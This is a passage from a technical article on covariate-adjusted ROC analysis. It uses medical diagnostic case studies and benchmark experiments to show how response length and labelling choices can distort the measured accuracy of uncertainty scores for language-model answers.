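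Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez state that this result holds even when the curves differ between covariate values, but it can fail in that case. For example, a score might be useless among short answers, where ROCₓ(t) = t, but informative among long answers, where ROCₓ(t) is 2t up to t = ½ and 1 beyond it. Every long answer scores higher than every short one, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long. A single threshold can then flag every long wrong answer and half of the long right ones, which catches 50 per cent of all wrong answers at an overall false positive rate of 25 per cent. Separate thresholds that flag 25 per cent of right answers at each length catch 25 per cent of the short wrong answers and 50 per cent of the long ones, which is 37.5 per cent overall. A pooled curve can therefore lie above the AROC in places even without confounding, if the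 score works better at some lengths than at others.

### Estimating the curve

All the estimators described here first estimate the distribution of scores among right answers at each covariate value, then calculate a placement value for every wrong answer, and finally estimate the distribution of those placement values. They differ mainly in how they do the first step.

The simplest approach divides the covariate into bins and compares each wrong answer with the right answers in its bin. For the six invented answers used earlier to draw an ROC curve, one bin can hold the three with at least eight tokens and the other the three with at most four. On the total score, the twelve-token wrong answer scores above the only right answer in its bin, so its placement value is 0. The eight-token wrong answer ties with that right answer, and a tie counts as half, so its placement value is ½. The three-token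 wrong answer scores above both right answers in its bin, so its placement value is 0. The average is 1/6, which makes the adjusted AUROC 5/6.

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Adjusted AUROC, two bins |
|---|---|---|
| total | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| average per token | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| number of tokens | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Adjustment removes the apparent accuracy of the token count. The total and the average have different adjusted AUROCs only because each bin mixes several lengths. Six answers are far too few for real use, and the long bin contains only one correct answer. The Stata software from Janes and colleagues requires at least two controls in every bin that contains a case.

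A regression can replace the bins when the covariate is continuous. The evaluator fits a line to the scores of the right answers,

score = β₀ + β₁ × length + error,

and uses it to predict the score of a right answer at any length. For each wrong answer, the evaluator subtracts the prediction for its length and divides by the standard deviation of the errors. The placement value is the share of right answers whose standardised errors are at least as large. Janes and colleagues either take this share directly from the data or assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

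The regression has to be fitted to the right answers alone. Otherwise, the estimated effect of length may include part of the difference between right and wrong answers. In the 200-answer example, score A needs no correction because its distribution is the same at both lengths among right answers, and likewise among wrong answers. But long answers have higher A scores on average because more of them are wrong. If A is normally distributed with equal spread among right and wrong answers, a regression on all 200 answers would subtract this difference between long and short answers and lower A's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.66. Fitting the regression to the right answers alone leaves the AUROC at 0.75.

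A straight line with constant spread may fit uncertainty scores badly. The total negative log-probability is a sum over tokens, so its spread among correct answers is likely to grow with length. A model with constant spread would then underestimate how often long correct answers get high scores, making the score seem better at detecting errors in long answers than it is. Kernel methods relax the assumptions of linearity and constant spread by estimating the mean and spread from correct answers with similar covariate values.

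Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez model the control results as a mixture of up to ten normal distributions whose means vary smoothly with the covariates, so the whole distribution can change with them. A sampling algorithm produces thousands of versions of the model that are plausible given the data. For each version, the method computes a placement value for every case and draws random weights for the cases to represent the uncertainty from having observed only some of them. The weighted distribution of placement values is one plausible AROC. The average of these curves is the estimate, and their spread gives an interval.

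A simulation study compared the flexible method with linear regression in six settings, using 100 datasets for each setting and sample size. When the true relation was linear, the flexible method did almost as well as linear regression. In the three settings where the relation was curved, linear regression gave wrong ROC curves, and larger samples didn't help because the error came from assuming a straight line. The flexible method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 92 and 99 per cent of the time.

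Methods that give similar areas can still give different thresholds. When Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez applied both methods to body mass index as a test for cardiovascular risk factors, the overall AROCs were close, but the thresholds for a 30 per cent false positive rate differed considerably. An evaluator who only wants to rank scores may be able to accept a rough model, but a user who plans to apply length-specific thresholds needs a more accurate one.

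### How the groups are weighted

With bins, the area under the AROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs within the bins, where each bin's weight is its share of the wrong answers. Other stratified estimates weight the same AUROCs differently. The stratified Mann-Whitney estimate pools the within-bin pairs of answers from all bins and reports the share in the correct order. Another estimate takes the plain average over the bins.

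Each method amounts to a different way of drawing a wrong answer and a right answer from the same group. The table applies the methods to score B, which has an AUROC of 0.55 among short answers and 0.65 among long ones.

| Method | How to draw the two answers | Weight of short, long | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AROC | draw a wrong answer, then a right one from its group | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.63 |
| stratified Mann-Whitney | draw from all same-group pairs | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 |
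| plain average | draw a group, then one answer of each kind | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 |
| AROC with the labels reversed | draw a right answer, then a wrong one from its group | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.57 |

The AROC is higher because 80 of the 100 wrong answers are long, and B works better on long answers. The stratified Mann-Whitney estimate weights the two groups equally because each has 1,600 pairs, 20 × 80 among the short answers and 80 × 20 among the long ones, so it happens to match the plain average. If 60 of the long answers were wrong instead of 80, the AROC would be 0.625, the stratified Mann-Whitney estimate 0.61 and the plain average 0.60. Score A gets 0.75 from every method because its AUROC is 0.75 in both groups.

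The last row matters for papers that treat right answers as the positive class. That choice doesn't affect the pooled AUROC, but it weights the AROC by the distribution of right answers instead of wrong ones. This changes the AROC unless accuracy is the same at every covariate value, so a paper that reports an AROC needs to state which answers it treats as cases. Janes and Pepe describe the medical counterpart, in which the threshold at each covariate value fixes the share of cases missed instead of the share of controls flagged.

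The choice of weights can't reverse the order of A and B, since A is better in both groups. It can change the ranking when each score is better in a different group. Suppose a score C has an AUROC of 0.70 among short answers and 0.60 among long ones. B then has a higher AROC than C, 0.63 to 0.62, but C has the higher stratified Mann-Whitney estimate, 0.65 to 0.60. The AROC suits a user who wants to catch as many errors as possible with the false positive rate fixed at each length. The plain average suits a benchmark whose designers want every task to count equally, regardless of how many answers or errors it contains.

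The weights also affect precision. For a score that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the standard error of an AUROC from W wrong and R right answers is about √((W + R + 1)/(12WR)), which is 0.07 in each length group of the example. Combining the groups gives a standard error of about 0.06 with the AROC's weights and 0.05 with equal weights. Pair weighting can let one large group dominate, because doubling a group's right and wrong answers quadruples its pairs but only doubles its wrong answers.

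### Modelling how accuracy changes with the covariate

An average can hide differences between groups. Inácio and colleagues studied HOMA-IR, a measure of insulin resistance, as a test for high cardio-metabolic risk. When they ignored age, its AUROC was about 0.69 in both women and men. When they allowed for differences by age, the test's accuracy was nearly constant among men but fell with age among women.

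They distinguish two ways of estimating such changes. An induced method models the test results of cases and of controls as functions of the covariate, then derives the ROC curve at each value from the two models. A direct method, often called ROC regression, makes the curve itself depend on the covariate. One common form is

ROCₓ(t) = Φ(α₀ + α₁Φ⁻¹(t) + α₂x),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A positive α₂ means that the marker becomes more accurate as x rises.

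The direct method can't use ordinary regression immediately, because nobody observes the height of an ROC curve for a single case. It creates a suitable outcome from the placement values in five steps:

1. Choose a set of false positive rates, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
2. Estimate the distribution of scores among controls at each covariate value.
3. Calculate the placement value of every case.
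4. For each case and each chosen rate t, record 1 if the placement value is at most t and 0 otherwise.
5. Fit a regression for binary outcomes to these records, with Φ⁻¹(t) and the covariate as predictors.

The method works because the average of the records at a given t and x is the height of the ROC curve there. Keeping x in the second step but leaving it out of the last gives a smooth estimate of the AROC.

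Janes and colleagues applied ROC regression to a newborn hearing test that measures sounds produced by the inner ear. The data covered 5,056 ears, 149 of them impaired. The estimated α₂ for age was 0.045, and the fitted coefficients imply that the AUROC rises from 0.52 at age 30 to 0.76 at age 50 on the study's scale. But the 95 per cent interval for α₂ runs from −0.010 to 0.100, so the data are also compatible with no change. With only 149 impaired ears, even a large apparent trend was hard to establish. If a benchmark has few wrong answers, it would be hard for the same reason to show that a score works better at some response lengths than at others.

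### Confidence intervals and tests

Evaluators usually compute a confidence interval for an AROC with the bootstrap. They resample the data with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, and repeat the whole estimation, including the model for the controls, perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the resulting estimates measures the uncertainty. Janes and Pepe tested this method on simulated data with between 100 and 1,000 cases and an equal number of controls. Their intervals had good coverage except when both the sample and the false positive rate were small.

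The resampling should follow how the data were collected. The hearing study tested both ears of many babies, and a baby's two ears tend to give similar results, so Janes and colleagues resampled babies instead of ears. On a benchmark with several answers to each question, the evaluator should resample questions. Treating every answer as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

To compare two scores, the evaluator calculates both AROCs in every bootstrap sample and records the difference. Janes and colleagues did this for two hearing tests, adjusting for age and sex. The adjusted AUROCs were 0.629 and 0.601, each with a standard error of about 0.026. Because both tests were run on the same ears, the standard error of the difference was 0.021, compared with 0.037 if the estimates had been independent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.069 to 0.012, so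 the study doesn't show which test is better. Uncertainty scores can likewise be calculated on the same answers, and reporting only a separate interval for each would make the comparison look much less precise than it is.

Other tests check whether a covariate matters at all. One kind checks whether the covariate-specific ROC curves are the same at every value of the covariate. *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga, 2024) points out that a covariate can matter even when these curves are identical, and instead tests whether the AROC equals the pooled curve. The method splits the data at random, estimates the pooled curve from one part and the AROC from the other, and measures the distance between them. It then resamples both parts to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce.

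Four simulated settings show how to interpret the result:

| Effect of the covariate | Covariate-specific curves | AROC and pooled curve |
|---|---|---|
| none | all the same | equal |
| changes results among cases only | differ | equal |
| shifts cases and controls together | all the same | differ |
| changes both the results and the separation | differ | differ |

In the second setting, the AROC and the pooled curve agree even though accuracy changes greatly with the covariate. They agree whenever the controls' results don't depend on the covariate. On a benchmark, an evaluator can first check this by plotting the scores of the right answers against length. If their distribution is the same at every length, adjustment won't change the curve, as with score A. A test that finds no difference is weaker evidence, particularly in a small sample, because splitting the data leaves fewer answers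 for each curve.

### Software

Janes and colleagues provide three commands for Stata, a commercial statistics program. The command roccurve estimates adjusted curves, comproc compares two markers, and rocreg fits ROC regressions. All three can adjust by bins or linear regression, and all use the bootstrap. They also have an option to count ties as half, which matters for stated confidence because a model may give the same figure, such as 0.9, for many answers. Without this option, tied pairs count as if the wrong answer had the lower uncertainty score, and the AUROC is too low.

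*ROCnReg* (Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, 2020) describes a free R package that estimates pooled, covariate-specific and adjusted ROC curves. The package can estimate the adjusted curve with linear regression, kernel methods or the Bayesian mixture model. The paper's example uses synthetic data that imitate a Spanish health survey of 2,840 people, with body mass index as the test for cardiovascular risk factors. The pooled AUROC was 0.759, and adjusting for age and sex lowered it to 0.656 (95 per cent interval 0.629 to 0.684). The Bayesian estimate took about two minutes on a desktop computer. The kernel method took 14 minutes for men and 28 for women, mostly because of its 500 bootstrap samples.

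The package also includes checks on the fitted model. One generates artificial data from the model and compares their shape with that of the real data. In the body mass index example, the flexible model reproduced the asymmetry of the real results, but the straight-line model did not. An evaluator could use the same check to test whether a model of the scores of right answers fits well enough to trust the placement values.

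### Sparse controls, coarse bins and several covariates

Adjustment needs right answers to compare with the wrong ones at every covariate value. If nearly all of the longest answers are wrong, there may be few or none. Janes and Pepe's variance formula for binned data shows the cost. Let wₓ be bin x's share of the wrong answers and rₓ its share of the right ones. The variance of the AROC at a given false positive rate t is approximately

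AROC(t)(1 − AROC(t))/W + Σₓ (wₓ²/rₓ) sₓ² t(1 − t)/R,

where W and R are the numbers of wrong and right answers and sₓ is the slope of the ROC curve in bin x at t. The first term comes from having a limited number of wrong answers, and the second from estimating the thresholds from a limited number of right ones.

The ratio wₓ²/rₓ is large when a bin has a large share of the wrong answers and a small share of the right ones. For a bin with 40 per cent of the wrong answers, the ratio is 0.4 if the bin also has 40 per cent of the right answers, but 8 if it has only 2 per cent of them. In one of Janes and Pepe's simulations, one group had 70 per cent of the cases but 30 per cent of the controls. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, with equal numbers of cases and controls overall, the second term was about four times the first. Giving the controls the same mix as the cases would have roughly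 halved the second term.

If a bin has no right answers, the evaluator has to merge it with another or leave out its wrong answers, which changes the population that the result describes. A regression will still produce a placement value by extending its line beyond the data, but the data cannot confirm that the line continues. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez found that even their flexible method gave more variable thresholds at the ends of the covariate's range. For length, many of the errors may be at the upper end.

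Wide bins avoid this shortage but leave some confounding, because answers in the same bin still differ in length. Suppose all lengths are equally common and the error rate rises steadily from 20 per cent for the shortest answers to 80 per cent for the longest. If length alone is the uncertainty score, its adjusted AUROC should be 0.50. Dividing the range of lengths into equal bins gives the following figures instead.

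| Number of bins | Adjusted AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 |

Two bins remove less than half of the apparent accuracy. An evaluator can run the same check on real data by including token count as one of the scores evaluated. If the adjusted AUROC for token count is still well away from 0.50, the bins are too wide. Narrower bins contain fewer right answers, which makes the estimate noisier. With only four right answers in a bin, the evaluator also can't set a threshold that flags 5 per cent of them.

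Stratifying by several covariates leaves even fewer answers in each stratum. Five length bins, ten tasks and three levels of difficulty produce 150 combinations, so a benchmark with 1,000 answers has fewer than seven in each on average. Many combinations would have no right answers or no wrong ones. Regression needs less data because it assumes a simple pattern, usually that each covariate adds a fixed amount to the score. That assumption can fail if, for example, scores rise with length in summarisation but not in arithmetic. The evaluator then has to let the effect of length differ between tasks. ROCnReg's kernel method accepts only one continuous covariate. Its Bayesian method can handle several, including interactions between them, but the evaluator has to choose which interactions to include.

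## Medical case studies: diagnostic tests whose accuracy changed after adjustment

Adjusting for a covariate has greatly lowered the measured accuracy of some diagnostic tests and barely changed that of others. The table lists six tests from five studies.

| Test | Covariates | Unadjusted AUROC | Adjusted or matched AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA blood test for prostate cancer | age | not reported | about 0.75 |
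| neural network for pneumonia | hospital | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| neural network for hip fracture | patient and hospital variables | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| second network for hip fracture | a shorter list of the same kind | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| voice recordings for COVID-19 | age, sex, symptoms, recruitment route | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| D-dimer blood test for blood clots | age, sex, clinical score | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The adjusted figures for PSA and pneumonia are calculations from published results. The researchers reported the others directly.

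### Prostate-specific antigen and age

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. PSA levels rise with age, and men with prostate cancer tend to be older than men without it. A pooled ROC curve therefore partly measures how well PSA separates older men from younger men.

Janes and Pepe illustrated the adjusted curve with data from the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin and beta-carotene in 22,071 male American doctors. Researchers stored blood samples taken at enrolment and later measured PSA in the samples of 429 men who developed prostate cancer within 12 years. For each case, they chose three controls who were within a year of the same age and had no prostate cancer diagnosis, for a total of 1,287 controls.

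In this matched sample, age no longer predicts disease, because cases and controls have nearly the same ages. But PSA still rises with age, so comparing 50-year-old cases with 75-year-old controls makes the unadjusted curve too low. This is the noncollapsibility described earlier. The analysis therefore has to compare each case with controls of the same age.

With age-specific thresholds that flagged 2.5 per cent of controls, PSA detected 18 per cent of the cancers (95 per cent interval 14 to 23). With thresholds that flagged 5 per cent, it detected 27 per cent (23 to 32). Accuracy hardly varied with age. Janes and Pepe don't report an AUROC, but these two points on their fitted curve imply a value of about 0.75, and rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.72 to 0.79. They also report no unadjusted figure from an unmatched group of men, so the study doesn't show how much age inflates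 the accuracy of PSA.

The same effect appears in the earlier example of 200 answers, where 20 short answers were wrong and 80 were right, and 80 long answers were wrong and 20 were right. An evaluator who pairs each wrong answer with a right one of the same length, without reusing any answer, can keep 20 wrong and 20 right answers at each length.

| Analysis | Answers used | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
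| all answers, pooled | 200 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| matched answers, pooled | 80 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| matched answers, adjusted | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| all answers, adjusted | 200 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Matching alone changes the estimate of score B's accuracy from too high to too low. Adjusting the matched sample raises the estimate to 0.60, which is still below 0.63 because matching dropped 60 of the 80 long wrong answers, and B works better on long answers. The Physicians' Health Study avoided this remaining error by keeping every case and matching controls to the cases. The adjusted curve is weighted by the covariate's distribution among cases, so choosing controls this way doesn't change what the curve estimates.

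### Pneumonia across hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest radiographs from two hospitals. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 per cent of radiographs had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH). For comparison, they ranked the radiographs by hospital alone, putting every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image.

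| Ranking | Within NIH | Within Mount Sinai | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.861 |
| network trained at NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 |
| network trained at Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 |
| network trained at both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 |

The network trained at both hospitals had a pooled AUROC of 0.931, well above its AUROC within either hospital. About 74 per cent of the pairs in the pooled test set compare a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. The pair formula implies that the network ranked about 98 per cent of all cross-hospital pairs correctly. Averaging the two within-hospital AUROCs, weighted by each hospital's number of pneumonia cases, gives an adjusted AUROC of 0.80.

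The network could easily have learned to recognise the hospital. A separate network trained to do this correctly identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It partly used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

The table contains a full Simpson's reversal, although Zech and colleagues don't call it one. Ranking images by hospital alone scores 0.09 higher than the NIH-trained network on the pooled images, but it does no better than chance within either hospital, where the network scores 0.750 and 0.695. This is a weaker example than the mammography networks described earlier, because one of the two "tests" uses nothing about the patient except the hospital, whereas both mammography networks were real cancer detectors. The other medical studies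 in this section report inflated accuracy, or little change, for one test at a time.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and from a third source, the Indiana University network.

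| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed on the two hospitals it was trained on. Its estimated performance on Indiana images was lower with all four unbalanced datasets than with balanced data. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but they suggest that a confounder can change what a model learns as well as how it scores. Adjusting the evaluation can expose this problem but can't fix the model. A probe trained to detect language-model errors could likewise learn to rely on response length.

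The two hospitals differed partly because Mount Sinai's images came mostly from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Its labels also differed, because they came from a program that read radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospital therefore affected both the true rate of disease and the labelling.

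Adjusting for hospital may also leave some confounding within Mount Sinai. Pneumonia was more common on portable radiographs from the wards than on those from the emergency department (41.1 per cent against 32.8 per cent), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. A network identified the department correctly in all 6,254 test images. The 0.805 for Mount Sinai could therefore partly reflect an ability to recognise the department.

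### Hip fractures and the choice of matching variables

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for this kind of confounding within one hospital system. They trained a network on 17,587 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai and tested it on 5,970 others, 207 of which showed a fracture. The image features also predicted all 19 patient and hospital variables they examined, including the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79).

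They then built matched test sets. For each radiograph with a fracture in turn, a program picked the most similar unused radiograph without a fracture as a control. It measured similarity with Gower's method, which combines differences in quantities such as age with mismatches in categories such as scanner model. They tested the same network throughout and changed only the controls.

| Variables matched | Radiographs | AUROC |
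|---|---|---|
| full test set, no matching | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| none, controls drawn at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| age, sex, body mass index, pain, recent fall | 416 | 0.67 |
| all of these and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random controls show that the smaller sample did not cause the drop. Matching on age and sex, the two most obvious covariates, also made almost no difference, so adjusting for those alone would have revealed little confounding. Adjusting a language-model benchmark only for length could likewise miss a dependence on subject or question format.

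The AUROC of 0.52 was calculated from a matched sample without adjustment, so it may be too low for the reason given for PSA, though probably only slightly. If the scores are normally distributed and the matched variables account for half of their variance, 0.52 corresponds to an adjusted AUROC of about 0.53. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval, 0.58, corresponds to about 0.61, so the network was at best a weak detector of the fractures themselves.

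Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an earlier hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues, trained on Australian data. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. The network first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which removed many clues at the edges, and it worked at a much higher resolution. It was also trained on about twice as many images, with a fracture rate of 12 per cent instead of 3. The Australian data recorded fewer variables to match on, so the check was less strict, but confounding by the recorded variables did not explain the network's accuracy.

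### COVID-19 in recorded speech

During the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 such papers, 44 of which reported an AUROC or a similar measure above 0.90. They collected their own recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive laboratory test. When they split the recordings randomly into training and test data, their best model reached an AUROC of 0.846 from a single spoken sentence.

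Most volunteers came through the national testing service, which people generally used because they had symptoms. As a result, 96 per cent of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27 per cent of the uninfected. A rule that flags anyone with a symptom would have an AUROC of 0.85 among these volunteers, the same as the audio model. In a general population where 65 per cent of infected people and 20 per cent of uninfected people have symptoms, the rule's AUROC would be 0.73.

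Coppock and colleagues matched people exactly instead of searching for the nearest control. They divided people into groups that shared a recruitment route, ten-year age band, sex and answers to six yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had a cough or a sore throat. From each group they took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, 907 of each in total. On this test set the AUROC was 0.619 (95 per cent interval 0.594 to 0.644).

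The fall from 0.846 to 0.619 slightly overstates the effect of matching because the two figures come from models trained on different parts of the data. The model that scored 0.619 on the matched test set scored 0.800 on an unmatched test set designed to differ from its training data. Training on matched data raised the score on the matched test set only to 0.635. The AUROCs within the matched groups were also consistent with 0.62, so noise from pooling the groups doesn't seem to explain the low result.

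Even the remaining AUROC of 0.62 may not come from the disease. In one exploratory check, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. This should have removed any sound specific to COVID-19 and lowered the AUROC to 0.50, which is chance, but a simpler model's AUROC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. The researchers attribute the remaining performance above chance to unmeasured confounders, which could include the recording environment or unreported symptoms, but describe the evidence as inconclusive.

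### D-dimer: similar accuracy, different thresholds

Adjusting for a covariate can leave the AUROC almost unchanged even when the covariate matters for using the test. D-dimer is a fragment that enters the blood when a clot breaks down, and a low level helps doctors rule out a clot in the lungs. *Covariate-specific ROC curve analysis can accommodate differences between covariate subgroups* (Lee, van Es and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 21,621 patients from 16 studies. The pooled AUROC was 0.87, and adjusting for age, sex, a clinical score or pairs of these barely changed it.

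Older patients have higher D-dimer levels and twice the rate of clots (18 per cent against 9 per cent). This should inflate the accuracy figure pooled across ages, but D-dimer also varies with age among people without clots, which should lower it. The two effects may roughly cancel.

| Age | AUROC | Threshold that detects 95% of clots | Patients without clots correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
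| under 50 | 0.88 | 402 ng/mL | 57% |
| 50 and over | 0.84 | 655 ng/mL | 47% |

Doctors already adjust the D-dimer threshold for age. For patients over 50, one rule replaces the usual 500 ng/mL with ten times the patient's age in years, so the threshold at age 70 is 700 ng/mL. The adjusted AUROC alone would not show why such a rule is useful.

Small differences between the pooled and adjusted figures in this study may come from the estimation method. The pooled threshold for detecting 95 per cent of clots was 686 ng/mL, higher than the threshold in either age group. That threshold should therefore detect fewer than 95 per cent of clots in each group, and so fewer than 95 per cent overall. Lee and colleagues estimated the pooled curve directly from the data but used a Bayesian model for the age groups, which probably explains the mismatch. An evaluator measuring the effect of adjustment should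 use the same kind of estimator for both the pooled and adjusted curves.

### What matching discards

Matching controls to cases is least expensive when researchers do it before taking the expensive measurement. In the Physicians' Health Study, researchers had to measure PSA in only 1,716 of more than 22,000 men. Janes and Pepe report that matching is the most efficient design when a covariate affects the marker but not its accuracy.

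Matching after data collection discards measurements. The fully matched hip-fracture set kept all 207 fractures but only 204 of the 5,763 radiographs without one. It covered 6 of the 11 scanners and 186 of the 2,256 patients. The COVID-19 study also lost infected people, because they outnumbered uninfected people in some groups. Its matched test set had 1,814 people, compared with 10,177 in the random test set, and the confidence interval was about three times as wide. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for matching during recruitment, so that fewer participants have to be excluded.

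The people who remain after matching may also differ from the population of interest. In the matched COVID-19 test set, 93 per cent of each group had symptoms, so the AUROC mostly measures how well the model separates infected from uninfected people with symptoms. It provides little information about people without symptoms, for whom a screening test might be most useful.

A matched sample also can't be used to measure how much a test adds to predictions made from the covariate, because matching makes the covariate useless as a predictor. The rule based on symptoms alone has an AUROC of 0.50 in the matched COVID-19 data. Coppock and colleagues therefore had to build another test set, with the symptom rates of the general population, to measure what the recordings added.

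A covariate-adjusted curve computed on the full data avoids most of this waste because it can use every case and control. But with more than a dozen covariates, as in the hip-fracture study, the groups would be too sparse, so nearest-neighbour matching may be more practical.

### Whether a test may use the confounder's information

One objection to adjustment is that a confounder can help predict disease. Older men are more likely to have prostate cancer, and people with a cough were more likely to have COVID-19. A test that picks up age or a cough therefore predicts disease better than one that doesn't, but adjustment removes this benefit from its score. Badgeley and colleagues accept this objection for systems that make decisions without a doctor, because such systems can benefit from patient and hospital variables even if nobody knows they use them.

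In these studies, however, someone usually knew the confounders before running the test, as hospital staff know where a radiograph was taken. In the hip-fracture study, the hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image alone, and adding the image to them brought no improvement. For COVID-19, a short questionnaire about symptoms and demographic details had an AUROC of 0.757 in the simulated general population, compared with 0.733 for the audio recording. Adding the recording to the questionnaire raised its AUROC by 0.03, to 0.787. Whether this gain would be useful depended on the infection rate and the burden of isolating people needlessly, and neither the questionnaire nor the combination was best in every scenario.

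Counting the same information twice can also make decisions worse. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat a high score from the network as separate evidence. But the score partly reflects the fall, and the radiologist has no way of knowing how much of it is new information. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on both together.

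The information may also stop being useful in another setting. The pneumonia network trained at both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.815 on the Indiana images, much closer to its adjusted figure of 0.80 than to its pooled 0.931. Zech and colleagues also describe a confounder that could be present in every hospital and still be useless. Radiographs of patients with a collapsed lung often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that learned to recognise the tube would score well on such images but could miss patients not yet treated.

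The case for adjustment is weaker when the covariate is hard to obtain. For example, a voice recording could be useful where people can't or won't report their symptoms, even if the model detects only those symptoms. This exception doesn't apply to response length, which is always easy to obtain.

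## Benchmark experiments that change how answers are marked correct

To isolate the label route, in which length affects the marking, an evaluator can keep the answers and their uncertainty scores fixed and change only the correctness function. If the ranking of methods then changes, the labels caused the change. Three studies from 2025 did this on question-answering benchmarks, mostly with small open models. Santilli and colleagues compared seven correctness functions with each other and with human marking. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE-L with an LM judge and tested response length itself as an uncertainty score. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a favourable choice of correctness function can improve a method's rank.

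### Seven correctness functions and 450 human-marked answers

Santilli and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B on questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". They compared eight uncertainty methods, including trained probes, and also ranked the answers by length alone, in tokens and in characters.

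Three of the seven correctness functions (ROUGE-L, ROUGE-1 and the F1 score from SQuAD) count shared words. BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare numerical representations of the texts. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether two texts agree. The seventh is a prompted LM judge, Qwen2.5-72B.

The ranking of methods changed with the correctness function, with large shifts for negative sequence probability, perplexity and the probes. Response length alone was competitive with the actual uncertainty methods when the correctness labels came from word overlap or numerical representations, but it ranked last when the labels came from AlignScore or the LM judge.

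To find out which labels to trust, the researchers collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The annotators decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference, and accepted extra detail that didn't contradict it. The LM judge and AlignScore agreed most with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in order in the answer. These three functions also ranked the uncertainty methods in similar orders.

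Much of the trouble with the other functions comes from the cut-off between right and wrong. If the reference is one word and a correct answer has n words, the ROUGE-L F1 score is 2/(n + 1). A cut-off of 0.5 therefore rejects every correct answer longer than three words, while 0.3 rejects those longer than five and 0.1 rejects those longer than nineteen. Few complete sentences have three words or fewer, so 0.5, a common cut-off, can label almost everything wrong. Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off varied between datasets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were.

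### Labelling errors that are independent of the score

Some labelling errors don't change the ranking of methods. Let A be a method's true AUROC, u the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and v the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose that the score and the label are independent given whether the answer is truly right. Each pair of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong is one of four kinds, because either label can be correct or incorrect.

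| The "wrong" answer is really | The "right" answer is really | Share of pairs | Share in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | vu | A |
| wrong | wrong | v(1 − u) | ½ |
| right | right | (1 − v)u | ½ |
| right | wrong | (1 − v)(1 − u) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (u + v − 1)(A − ½).

The factor u + v − 1 is the same for every method scored on the same answers. If it is positive, the errors move every AUROC toward 0.5 without changing the expected order of the methods.

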